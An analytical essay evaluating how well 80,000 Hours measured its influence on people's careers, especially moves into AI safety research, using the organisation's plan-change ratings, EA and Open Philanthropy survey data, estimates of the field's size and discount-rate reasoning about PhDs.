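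80,000 Hours counted people who intended to follow the advice, even if they had not yet applied for anything. Staff left harder questions, such as whether the new plan was better and whether the person would have changed anyway, to a separate evaluation every year or two.

The figures for the early years are unreliable. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports that staff had collected 107 cases by December 2013. The later *Update on number of significant plan changes* gives a running total that starts at only 26 in 2013 and reaches 453 by the end of 2015.

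### How the ratings worked

Staff sorted the changes into categories because a student who switches degree and a lawyer who leaves to run a charity probably won't do the same amount of good. Until 2017 the categories were 0.1, 1 and 10. Staff then added 100 and 1,000 because they had come to think some changes rated 10 were worth closer to 100 times as much as a change rated 1. In 2018 they stopped tracking the 0.1 category and started recording negative ratings for people whose careers they had made worse.

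Each change counted for as many points as its rating. In 80,000 Hours' own example, two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 added up to 21 points.

The table shows typical changes in each category. The last column is 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate of the average value of a change, expressed as a donation that would have done as much good.

| Rating | Typical change | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give away 10% of income, or switching to a more useful degree subject | $7,000 |
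| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety, or taking a junior job at an effective altruist nonprofit | $100,000 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or the Future of Humanity Institute | $1.6 million |
| 1,000 | Similar to a rated-100 change, but with roughly ten times the impact | $20 million |

80,000 Hours often described a rated-10 change as someone with roughly a 10% chance, and in practice a bit more, of succeeding in a rated-100 career. So when staff gave ten new graduate students 10 points each, they expected perhaps one or two to reach a position that earned 100. This is a sensible way to value an uncertain plan, but a reader could easily mistake "50 rated-10 plan changes" for 50 new researchers.

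### The yearly totals

These figures are as reported in the review for 2018 by 80,000 Hours (2019). They cover all fields, and each year ends in November.

| Year | Rated 1 | Rated 10 | Rated 100 | Rated 1,000 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 2014 | 57 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 266 |
| 2015 | 144 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 614 |
| 2016 | 653 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 1,084 |
| 2017 | 632 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2,211 |
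| 2018 | 487 | 38 | 10 | 0 | 1,713 |

80,000 Hours originally reported 19 rated-10 changes for 2016. It later moved three of them into the new rated-100 category, which left 16.

Adding up a row or column doesn't give the number of people. If staff rated someone 1 in 2014 and 10 in 2015, that person appears in both years, though the second entry adds only nine points. This was common. In 2017, 69% of the rated-10 changes came from people who already had a rated-1 change.

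The dates are also misleading, because staff counted a change when they found out about it, and on average a rated-10 change came about two years after the person first used the website. So most of the people in the 2017 row had started reading in about 2015, when the site had a third of the traffic. Staff usually recorded about seven rated-10 changes a month in late 2017, but they recorded 11 and 13 in two months when they made a special effort to assess their impact.

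The points depend heavily on a few people. The yearly total fell by 23% between 2017 and 2018, but it would have risen by 31% without the single change rated 1,000. The rated-10 column is therefore a better guide than the points to how many people followed the AI safety advice.

### How many were going into AI safety?

*Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (80,000 Hours, 2016) described a pipeline of about 50 people (46 exactly) in technical AI safety research. All 46 had reported a plan change in 2015 or 2016, wanted to work on AI safety research, were worried about threats to humanity's survival, had studied a relevant quantitative subject, and had switched towards this path because of 80,000 Hours. By then, 80,000 Hours' AI safety career review had received more than 8,000 views, according to its annual review (80,000 Hours, 2016).

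The 46 included people at very different stages, since an undergraduate with a plan and a professor would both meet those conditions. A year later, over 15 people were in graduate school. Even if all of them came from the group of 46, they would make up only about a third of it, though some of the others may still have been finishing their first degrees.

One of the students had published a paper on AI safety, and three more were working on their own. That was a respectable start for people in the first years of a long degree, but it was far too early to tell whether they would become good researchers.

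According to 80,000 Hours, over half of the people who changed their plans towards technical safety followed a similar path. They were in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew about effective altruism without being active in it. They read the material on AI safety, found its advice on what to do next much more concrete than anything else available, and applied for coaching.

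Of the 50 people whose changes were rated 10 in 2017, nine worked at effective altruist organisations, five were moving towards AI policy or strategy, and four had switched to earning to give. The other 32 were in technical safety, operations and management jobs at AI organisations, work on pandemics, or anything else. Jobs at effective altruist organisations were the largest group outside AI, so technical safety probably accounted for between ten and 30 of the changes.

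Little of this can be due to the review of machine learning PhDs, which was published in June 2017. American universities usually take PhD applications around December for the following autumn, so most students enrolled by the end of 2017 had probably applied before the review came out. The 2015 career review, the 2016 syllabus and the coaching are more likely causes.

The number of people moving into technical safety fell in 2018. 80,000 Hours attributed the fall to its decision to ask for a higher level of ability from people entering the field.

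The counts provide almost no evidence of how many people followed the engineering advice. 80,000 Hours published its guide for programmers in November 2018, the last month of that reporting year. The guide had 19,000 views that year, but anyone who retrained because of it would have been counted later, if at all.

### From 162,640 visitors to eight plan changes

80,000 Hours also traced how readers became plan changes, using September 2017 as a typical month. Again, this covers all fields.

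| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | 162,640 | |
| Spent at least five minutes on an article about a problem or career | 3,042 | 2% of visitors |
| Applications for coaching | 225 | 7% of those readers |
| Applicants in the top tier | 43 | 19% of applications |
| People coached | 41 | 95% of the top tier |
| Rated-10 changes expected within 6 months | 4.1 | 10% of people coached |
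| Rated-10 changes expected within 18 months | 8 | 20% of people coached |

So staff expected about one change rated 10 for every 20,000 visitors and one for every five people they coached. Most of the filtering happened before anyone spoke to an adviser.

The stages don't follow a single group of people from start to finish. Of the 274 top-tier applicants staff tracked in 2017, 48% came through an appeal on the website and 23% through the movement's conferences. The rest came from referrals, other contacts or unknown sources. Some applicants may not have spent five minutes on an article that month, so the 7% figure probably overstates how often a serious reader applied.

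The last two rows are forecasts. 80,000 Hours based the six-month figure on its recent results, but called the 18-month figure a rough estimate. (It did record seven rated-10 changes that September, but most of them came from earlier coaching.)

Later results make the longer forecast look optimistic. 80,000 Hours advised 278 people between June and December 2017, and by the end of 2018 it had credited this group with 646 points. Four rated-100 changes made up 400 of those, so the other 246 points could include at most about 25 rated-10 changes. That is roughly one success for every ten people after 12 to 18 months, about what staff had expected after six. There is no sign that the rate doubled, though some changes may have come later and staff had also become stricter about what they counted.

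80,000 Hours spent $65,000 that month, or about $8,100 for each of the eight changes it expected. Even if only four happened, each cost about $16,000, still far below the $100,000 that staff thought an average rated-10 change was worth. The $100,000 estimate is the weakest part of this comparison, because it depends on guesses about what these people would achieve and what they would have done otherwise.

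### Plans and results

Many of the people counted in the 2017 figures had not done much yet. 80,000 Hours roughly divided that year's large plan changes into three groups and compared them with 2016's.

| Progress | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Had changed plans but not passed a major milestone | 18% | 30% |
| Had passed a milestone but were still building career capital | 11% | 30% |
| Were already having an impact | 72% | 40% |

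80,000 Hours counted entering graduate school as a milestone, and publishing research or taking a nonprofit job as having an impact. Most of the people without a milestone had applied to a graduate programme but had not yet received an offer.

The figures shifted because more people were preparing for research careers, which take years of training. This would be expected if the PhD advice was working, but it also means the count grew fastest where it was hardest to check, because someone who began a five-year American PhD in autumn 2017 would not finish until 2022.

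Staff lowered a rating when they learned that someone hadn't followed through. By the end of 2018 they had recorded 133 rated-10 changes in total and downgraded nine. Seven of those downgrades came in 2018, when staff began checking old cases more rigorously, so the earlier record probably looked better than it should have. They had also given five negative ratings, four of −1 and one of −10, but thought they had missed others.

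80,000 Hours also realised that its standard for a rated-10 change had become stricter during 2018. Even after rescoring several cases, it thought the year's count was about 20% too low. Correcting for that would raise the count from 38 to about 47, almost the same as in 2017. Staff also considered the more worrying explanation that advising had become less effective. The share of people who made a rated-10 change within six months might have fallen by about 24%, depending on how many hours staff had really spent on advising.

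Staff found fewer rated-1 changes because fewer people answered the survey. Staff had removed several prominent requests to fill it in, and responses dropped from 6,680 in 2017 to 3,909 in 2018. They also stopped examining every response closely and estimated the number of rated-1 changes partly from a random sample.

The counts include people who later dropped out, but they also leave out people who followed the advice without telling 80,000 Hours, such as someone who read the syllabus, did a PhD and joined a safety team. This second group could be large, because very few readers filled in a survey, but no count of it exists.

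### What would have happened anyway?

A person can sincerely credit 80,000 Hours with a decision they would have made without it. To allow for this in the ratings, staff estimated the chance that 80,000 Hours had not caused the change at all, and then the chance that the person would later have moved into an equally good role anyway. 80,000 Hours said these two adjustments could cut the value of a change by 20% or less in some cases and by 80% or more in others.

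For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person and wrote up what had happened. They usually also asked donors and organisations in the field to estimate what the change was worth. For everyone else, they relied much more on the survey answers.

The second adjustment can reduce the estimate by a factor of 15. By late 2017, 80,000 Hours had recorded 100 changes rated 10 on its old scale. If each person had 30 years of work left and would never have changed course without the advice, the advice had redirected 3,000 years of work. If it had only brought each change forward by two years, which staff considered a conservative assumption, the total was 200 years. Staff had put in about 19 years of work by then, so the advice had redirected about 158 times as much work as they put in under the first assumption and 11 times as much under the second.

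Both assumptions are too simple, but the second seems closer to the truth for many of these people. Most of those 80,000 Hours coached already had some involvement in effective altruism, where many other people were talking about AI.

#### When several groups claim the same person

Sharing the credit is a separate problem, which 80,000 Hours illustrated with an imaginary person called Sally, who makes a career change worth 50 units of good. Group A spends 49 hours helping her and Group B spends one hour, and she needed both groups' help to make the change. Each group can truthfully say that the whole change depended on it, so each claims 50 units, and together they claim twice as much good as Sally did.

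Now suppose that help from either group would have been enough to persuade Sally. Group A made no difference, because Group B would have persuaded her anyway, and Group B made no difference for the same reason. Neither can claim credit, even though Sally would not have changed if both had been absent.

80,000 Hours knew that this was unsatisfactory but had not found a better method. Its measure is still useful for working out what would have been lost if 80,000 Hours alone had not existed. It is misleading when someone adds up several organisations' claims to find out how many researchers the whole movement produced, or when a donor uses those claims to decide how to divide money between the organisations.

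The first of Sally's two cases was probably common. Staff found that the larger changes almost always involved in-person contact with them or with other people in effective altruism. In 2018 they asked 39 people with rated-10 changes what had mattered most. Online research came first with 21 votes and one-on-one advising second with 12. All the answers they reported referred to something 80,000 Hours provided or to talking to someone in "our community". The results therefore indicate which of its services people valued, without measuring how much they owed to another organisation or to a friend.

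### Zac Kenton's move from physics

Zac Kenton's move from physics to AI safety shows how hard it is to measure the career guide's effect on one person. According to 80,000 Hours, he had planned to stay in academia. The guide introduced him to effective altruism, and he joined Giving What We Can (the group behind the 10% pledge), got to know people in the movement and decided to switch.

He then had a data science job at ASI, and some of the people he worked with there shared his interest in AI safety. His advising session was after he left his PhD and covered which jobs to apply for, contacts and publishing. As a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, he worked with Yarin Gal, a professor there, and was based at the Future of Humanity Institute.

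80,000 Hours can reasonably claim some of the credit. Its guide played a part at the start, and the organisation was involved again when Kenton needed contacts and a plan. His case is also stronger than that of someone who had only applied to graduate school, because he had followed through.

But Giving What We Can, his colleagues at ASI, and the researchers who gave him advice and a job could all say they had helped. A physicist with his mathematical training might also have moved into machine learning for ordinary career reasons. 80,000 Hours probably made more of a difference to his choice to work on safety.

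The size of the discount depends on what he would have done without the guide. Suppose staff valued his move at 100 points before the discount (an invented figure). If he would almost certainly have stayed in physics, they might take off 20%, leaving 80 points. If a colleague would have interested him in AI safety a year or two later, they might take off 80%, leaving 20. The published account doesn't include an estimate of what he would otherwise have done.

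80,000 Hours did give an estimate of its effect on some other people. Michael Page, a lawyer who had been earning to give, left to work for an effective altruist charity after reading 80,000 Hours' article on talent gaps, and later worked on AI policy at OpenAI. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had led him to start this kind of work two years earlier than he otherwise would have. This is a more modest claim than a complete change of direction, and more believable because he already knew the movement.

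A count of new machine learning PhD students would also miss people like Kenton, who entered the field without that degree.

### What later evaluations changed

In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at 80,000 Hours' main funder, Open Philanthropy, checked the organisation's claims by contacting some of the people behind the top plan changes in its 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' effect on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two.

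80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls this the most important mistake the organisation discovered that year. Staff reviewed their records and concluded that they had been too ready to believe they had changed the whole direction of someone's career. They had been especially wrong about people with existing ties to effective altruism, who often got help from others in the movement. Of the 21 changes they had rated 100 or higher by the end of 2018, five (roughly a quarter) failed the new standard.

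Staff also found that when they had led someone to change careers earlier, they had ignored the skills the person would have gained by waiting. For example, a data scientist who moves into AI safety two years early gives up two years of experience that would have made them more useful when they arrived.

Cotra's correction applies to the top changes, but most of the graduate students were in a lower category. If 80,000 Hours had overstated its influence on them by the same factor, "over 15" would be equivalent to about eight students who would not otherwise have been there. The true figure could be higher, because the typical student had not been active in effective altruism before reading the website, or lower, because staff had investigated these cases less thoroughly.

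80,000 Hours replaced the points system, which many of its donors had not found useful. It spent about a year of one person's time on two new methods. One applied fixed criteria to a wide range of plan changes, so that different staff would give the same answer. The other investigated more closely the few changes that seemed to matter most. With both methods, staff no longer took people's word for how much 80,000 Hours had influenced them.

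In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported a net total of 11 new "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based plan changes". Neither figure is comparable with the old ratings. 80,000 Hours also cut its estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018 and 2019 by 20% and raised its estimate for 2016 and 2017.

80,000 Hours concluded that it had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a bigger budget, so the drop from 50 to 38 was only partly due to stricter scoring. Its best guess was that the rapid growth in its readership between 2015 and 2017 had brought in many people who were ready to change course, and that this could happen only once.

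More recently, 80,000 Hours (2025) has reported simpler figures: it knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. It also carried out 491 searches for employers from 2023 onwards, and knew of about 24 placements in which its help had made some difference to the search. Placements are much easier to verify than intentions, but they don't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

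*Do AI safety talent programmes work? Nobody has run the study*, a forum post, found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to answering that question. In 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person hired. The same question applies to the graduate students of 2017. If they had not taken up their places, universities would probably have given the places to other strong applicants, so the gain for AI safety depended on whether those applicants would also have worked on it.

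## What does outside evidence show about its influence?

A survey run by another organisation found that, by 2018, more newcomers were discovering effective altruism through 80,000 Hours than through any other source. There is much less outside evidence that 80,000 Hours brought people into AI safety research. The field was so small that even a few recruits would have been a noticeable share of it, but machine learning was growing so fast that some of them might have joined anyway.

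### How newcomers found the movement

The EA Survey is a yearly questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. Rethink Charity ran it from 2017 to 2019, and Rethink Priorities ran it in 2020. Respondents said where they had first heard of the movement and what had got them more involved.

*EA Survey 2017 Series* ranked 80,000 Hours fifth among the places where respondents first heard of effective altruism, behind personal contacts; LessWrong; other books, articles and blog posts; and the blog SlateStarCodex. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford, who wrote it, cautioned that some respondents were recalling events from long ago.

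In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, 2,593 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. Among those who first heard of it in 2016, 9% did so through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% for 2017 and 25% for 2018. About 700 respondents first heard of it in 2017, so 13% is roughly 90 people. The 2018 figure covers fewer people because the survey took place partway through the year.

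Later surveys suggest that 25% was a peak or a fluke. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* gives 17% for people who first heard of effective altruism in 2018 or 2019, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives 16.5% for those who got involved in 2020.

| Survey | First heard through 80,000 Hours, all respondents | Same, recent joiners only | Called it important in getting them involved |
|---|---|---|---|
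| 2018 | 8% | 25% | About 50% of those who joined in 2017 or 2018 |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 17% | 47.8% |
| 2020 | 12.8% | 16.5% | 50.7% |

The last column is much higher than the others because many people heard of effective altruism somewhere else and came across 80,000 Hours afterwards.

These surveys aren't completely independent of 80,000 Hours, which helped to publicise at least one of them. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* shows that 465 respondents in 2020, or 23%, reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours. People who follow an organisation closely enough to click on its survey link are more likely to say it influenced them. If these respondents were twice as likely as the others to have discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours, leaving them out would lower the 12.8% to about 10%, so this bias doesn't change the overall result.

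Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 37.1% of respondents put the 80,000 Hours website among the largest influences on their ability to do good. But 9.6% said 80,000 Hours had had a negative influence on their involvement, and only personal contacts were named more often (13.2%). Rethink Priorities thought these two probably drew the most complaints because so many people had dealt with them. Like 80,000 Hours' own surveys, this one missed people who had been put off and left.

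### From the movement to AI safety

People can join effective altruism without becoming AI safety researchers. Rethink Charity (2019) asked respondents which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in, and 1,206 people answered.

| Field | Respondents with at least three years |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 27.2% |
| Machine learning | 103 people (8.5%) |
| Technical AI safety | 13 people (1%) |

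Eight times as many people had a background in machine learning as in technical AI safety. Even if 80,000 Hours had recruited all 13 people with a background in technical AI safety, that would be a tiny part of its effect on the movement's membership.

Because of the three-year threshold, the figure of 13 undercounts the people entering the field. A student who began a machine learning PhD in autumn 2017 had only about two years of graduate study by 2019, so the count would miss most people who followed the PhD advice, as well as anyone who retrained as an engineer after the 2018 guide. The survey also leaves out safety researchers who don't identify with effective altruism.

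Many more people were interested in the field than had experience in it. Just over half of survey respondents (1,025) said they had changed their career plans because of effective altruist principles, and AI risk was among the causes they most often wanted to work on. The survey didn't establish how many of those plans would lead to jobs.

Rethink Charity also found that people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were more likely to have applied for a job at an effective altruist organisation, even after adjusting for education, income, attendance at the movement's conferences and other factors. But people who already wanted such a job may have sought coaching for that reason, and the data didn't show which came first. Among people who had applied, the analysts found no clear link between coaching and having worked at one of these organisations, though the 309 people in that analysis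 were too few to rule out a modest effect. Few of these organisations did machine learning research, so the results are weak evidence about AI safety careers.

LessWrong was another route into the field. About 4% of its members in the survey had three years' experience in technical AI safety, compared with 1% of all respondents. The numbers are very small, but they fit with the site's interest in AI, which began well before 80,000 Hours wrote its first career review on the subject.

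### Open Philanthropy's survey

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed a group much closer to 80,000 Hours' target audience. Most of them were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the very long-term future. That includes AI safety, but also work on pandemics, policy and building the movement.

Open Philanthropy chose people to survey by asking well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good. It mainly wanted people who had come to seem promising since mid-2017. It invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got answers from 217. The questionnaire was meant to take two hours, but many people needed longer.

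*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences respondents described probably took place between 2015 and 2018, nearly the same period as the PhD and engineering advice.

#### How respondents divided the credit

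Respondents first described how they came to do this work and chose the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They could name anything, including a parent or a medical degree. They then rated a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and picked the three that had helped them most.

Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points:

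| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Slightly helped | 1 |
| Helped | 3 |
| Helped a lot | 10 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot | −10 |

In some versions of the results, people counted for more if Open Philanthropy's advisers thought their careers were more valuable.

Rose lists 80,000 Hours among seven influences that scored strongly however Open Philanthropy calculated the scores. The others were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (who co-founded MIRI) and Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work helped to inspire the movement.

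80,000 Hours' strong results when people named influences without a list are important because a list can prompt them to credit any organisation they like. This effect can be large. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unaided. 80,000 Hours tied for first place with local groups on one of the unaided measures.

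No effort on the survey's list received more than 10% of the points, so 80,000 Hours had at most a tenth of the credit. The highest-scoring effort received about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought that a few efforts might turn out to be over 100 times as important as the rest.

Respondents also gave a lot of the credit to individual people. Open Philanthropy asked for their most important influences and, counting only organisations, people, written works and meeting places, found that about 40% of the credit went to organisations and about 30% to specific people they had dealt with directly. Written works got about 15% and meeting places about 10%. The line between organisations and people is blurred, because Open Philanthropy normally split the credit for 80,000 Hours coaching equally between the organisation and the adviser.

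This is the best outside evidence that 80,000 Hours influenced people's careers as well as their opinions. It fits 80,000 Hours' own account that it was often one of several groups that helped the same person.

#### What the selection leaves out

Rose acknowledges that these are mainly "success stories". Suppose 80,000 Hours persuaded 100 people to try to work in AI safety, and ten did well while 90 gave up. The ten might be in the survey and would probably rate 80,000 Hours highly, but almost none of the 90 would have received an invitation.

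The selection also left out many people who had come to AI safety by other routes, such as ordinary academic work, because Open Philanthropy wanted respondents who knew the movement's ideas or had a strong relationship with someone in it. The survey therefore shows that 80,000 Hours mattered to successful people within the movement, but it can't show what share of all AI safety researchers 80,000 Hours influenced.

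The organisers were not neutral either. Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder, some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations on the list, and leaders of 80,000 Hours and several others commented on the design. This doesn't mean the results are wrong. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which of its grants were working and encouraged respondents to criticise organisations even on a gut feeling, but respondents knew that a major funder would see their names next to their answers.

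### How large a share could a few dozen recruits have been?

Estimates of the field's size vary widely, partly because people disagree about who counts. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which AI Impacts (2017) republished from the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, gives some of the most specific early figures. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one. The total was roughly a dozen people, not counting academics.

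*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, collects several later estimates and adds its own. A follow-up, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), originally implied that there were about 50 technical researchers in 2015. A commenter who was involved at the time remembered 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

| Year | Technical AI safety researchers | Source of the estimate |
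|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | A commenter's memory of everyone researching catastrophic risk from AI |
| 2017 | About 30 | Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, looking back in 2022 |
| 2020 | About 50 | A Vox article |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | A presentation |
| 2022 | About 100 | Todd, counting ten groups of about ten people |
| 2022 | About 300, and plausibly anywhere from 99 to 558 | The 2022 post's count of each organisation's researchers |
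| 2025 | About 600 | The 2025 follow-up |

Todd's figure for 2017 is consistent with the others, though he is not an outside source. In August 2020 Schuett and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers. That is more than the table would suggest, but the group included people who worked on governance.

The field was so small that 80,000 Hours could make a difference by recruiting a few people. At the end of 2017, it knew of over 15 graduate students who were aiming for technical safety because of its advice. That was about half the number of people then working in the field, though the students were still training.

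A comparison with 2022 is fairer, because most of the students could have finished by then. The table shows three possible numbers of recruits: 15, the number of students; about half that, to allow for 80,000 Hours' tendency to overstate its influence; and 30, the most people who could have made large changes towards technical safety in 2017.

| Recruits working on technical safety in 2022 | Share of a field of 100 | Share of a field of 300 |
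|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 3% |
| 15 | 15% | 5% |
| 30 | 30% | 10% |

These shares assume that everyone finished and stayed, which is unlikely, but they also leave out people who made the change in other years or followed the advice without telling 80,000 Hours. A share between 3% and 15% seems plausible. That would be a lot for such a small organisation, though most of the field would still have come from elsewhere.

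Headcounts are also a poor measure of how much research people did. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cited a paper that found fewer than 20 new alignment preprints and forum posts in 2017 and over 400 in 2022. Much of that increase came from posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site that started in 2018.

### Would the machine learning boom have brought them anyway?

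Machine learning was attracting huge numbers of students who had no particular interest in safety. Batty's 2017 review of the PhD reported that many departments were receiving record numbers of applications. The degree led to well-paid jobs and the subject was exciting, so a strong mathematics or computer science graduate had good reasons to choose it without 80,000 Hours suggesting it.

The boom in machine learning might account for most of the growth in safety research. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* quoted a claim that the annual number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. If that was true between 2017 and 2022, the number rose by a factor of about 5.7. A safety field that started with 30 people and grew at the same rate would have had about 170 by 2022, which is between the two estimates of 100 and 300. Safety research could therefore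 have grown this much without becoming a larger share of machine learning.

This is only a rough check, because it counts papers rather than people. Nothing guaranteed that safety would keep its share of a growing subject. People had to persuade new students that the problem was real and pay them to work on it. The boom is a good explanation of why people studied machine learning, but a poor one of why a few of them then chose safety over much larger and better-known fields.

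80,000 Hours was one of several possible reasons for that second choice. Others were Bostrom's book, AlphaGo's victory, the new Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy's money. All five could have influenced a student who started a PhD in 2017, and the student might not know which was decisive.

### The missing comparison group

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare people who got the advice with people who didn't but were similar in ability, subject, year of graduation and prior interest in AI safety. Prior interest is the hardest to match, because people who are already interested are more likely to look for the advice.

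80,000 Hours had a good opportunity to test the influence of its advising in 2018, when thousands of people joined the waiting list and only 217 got advice. It could have chosen at random among applicants it considered about equally promising, then checked five years later how many of those with and without advice were working on AI safety. Because the selection was random, the boom and other outside factors would have affected both groups about equally.

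The trial could have been moderate in size. If advice raised the share of people who entered the field from 2% to 10%, about 130 people in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. If it raised the share only from 5% to 10%, the trial would need about 430 in each group, or roughly two years of advising at the 2018 rate.

80,000 Hours also created a rough natural experiment in 2018, when it unexpectedly lost a team member for over six months and gave less advice than it had planned. Researchers could compare good applicants from those months with similar ones who applied when advisers had more time, although advisers probably still saw the most promising people first.

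Neither comparison would measure the effect of the website, because nearly everyone on the waiting list had already read it. To measure that effect, researchers could survey whole year groups of machine learning PhD students, including those with no interest in safety, about what they had read before they applied. They could then check whether the share working on safety rose faster among readers of 80,000 Hours than among students who knew about AI risk from other sources. This would be weaker evidence than a lottery, because readers chose to visit the site.

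Nobody seems to have run a comparison like this, as the forum post on AI safety talent programmes concluded.

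## Was a five-year degree a sensible bet while AI moved so fast?

A student who began an American PhD in autumn 2018 would usually finish in 2023 or 2024. That left plenty of time to use the training if powerful AI was decades away, but if it was close, the student might spend half the remaining time in graduate school. 80,000 Hours changed its mind about this trade-off more than once while it was giving the advice.

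### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord explained in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* why some work on threats to humanity's survival is worth more when done later and some when done sooner.

Ord's main reason for waiting was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools make it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

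Education is best done early, because people then have more years to use their skills. Recruiting is also best done early, since recruits can bring in more recruits. And some research has to be done in stages, so people can't leave it all to the last minute, though Ord was least certain about how much this mattered.

By this reasoning, a PhD was a good way to spend the early years. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median was 2050. He expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, first favouring building the movement, then gathering flexible resources, and then specialist technical work.

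### What a discount rate means for a PhD

A discount rate on labour measures the urgency as the rate at which work loses value each year it is delayed. At 20% a year, one year of research now is worth 1.2 years of equally good research next year. Over five years this compounds to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so someone who did nothing useful while training would have to be about two and a half times as useful afterwards to justify the wait.

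Most PhD students do some useful research, which makes the test easier to pass. If their work during the degree is half as valuable as what they would have done in a job, they only need to become about 1.7 times as useful. But people also get better in jobs, and if five years in one would have made the same person 1.5 times as useful, the figure goes back up to about 2.2.

In its *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), 80,000 Hours tried to estimate the discount rate. Staff asked leaders in the movement to think of their last good hire and say how long a delay would make getting two such people later as good as getting one immediately. The median answer was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year.

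| Discount rate | Where it comes from | How useful a researcher must be after five years, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | Illustration | 0.8 times |
| 0% | Illustration | The same |
| 12% | A low answer (10th percentile) | 1.8 times |
| 20% | Illustration | 2.5 times |
| 41% | The median answer | Nearly 6 times |
| 169% | A high answer (90th percentile) | About 140 times |

Three of the 24 people who answered gave a delay of six months, which implies a rate of 300%.

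I wouldn't put much weight on these answers, and neither did 80,000 Hours, which warned readers not to change their careers substantially because of them. The question was confusing. Some leaders placed little value on the second person because they had no use for two people with the same skills, which made them look more impatient than they were.

The same survey gives a rough idea of whether anyone could become six times as useful. Leaders put a median value of $3 million on keeping a recent senior hire for three years and $450,000 on keeping a junior one, a ratio of almost seven. A degree that turned a junior hire into a senior one would therefore pay off even at 41%. But the typical senior hires were chief executives and directors, and few people get those jobs straight after a PhD. The degree was a reasonable bet at 20% for someone likely to lead research, but hard to justify at 41%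 unless the student did a lot of valuable work along the way.

### The dispute over career capital

80,000 Hours' 2017 career guide encouraged patience. According to the organisation's *What you should know about our updated career guide*, it advised readers to focus on "transferable career capital", meaning the kind useful in many different jobs. It recommended consulting as one way to get this.

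That December 80,000 Hours complained about readers going into consulting and software engineering, under the heading "People misunderstand our views on career capital". It distinguished flexible career capital from the narrow kind, which is useful in only a few careers. Knowledge of AI safety and contacts in the field would be narrow, but someone who had already decided to work on AI would usually gain more from them than from two years in consulting. Readers could also gain career capital in jobs that did good straight away.

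"Misunderstand" was a little unfair to the readers, who had followed the guide fairly accurately. 80,000 Hours admitted that it had overemphasized flexibility. It had also placed consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top of a career ranking, and its career quiz still rated them highly.

Its other argument was that discount rates for people who shared the movement's aims were "quite high" in some priority paths and seemed to have risen. The evidence for this was thin. In the 2017 survey of leaders, 80,000 Hours had asked for a discount rate on donations, for which the median was 14%, but not for one on labour. It had also asked what going without a recent hire for three years would cost. The large sums that leaders named suggested urgency, but these were rough guesses about people already in their jobs.

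80,000 Hours began 2018 with very high discount rates. During the year, staff realised there were other reasons for the rates to be low, and by the end of it they gave some weight to very high, low and even negative rates. A negative rate means that the same work is worth more if it comes later. Ord's argument can produce a negative rate, because if research would be worth ten times as much after 20 years, the rate would be about −11% a year.

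This position was honest but of little help to someone deciding about a PhD. Depending on the rate they chose, the degree had to make them several times as useful to be worthwhile, or didn't have to make them more useful at all.

Over the same year, 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on entering a priority path directly instead of first building flexible career capital, but it was slow to tell readers. Staff had planned to publish a clarification in January 2018. They drafted two articles on career capital and published neither that year because Todd had little time to write. The old page stayed up without a warning until a reader criticised it on the EA Forum, and 80,000 Hours agreed that it should have added a warning a year earlier.

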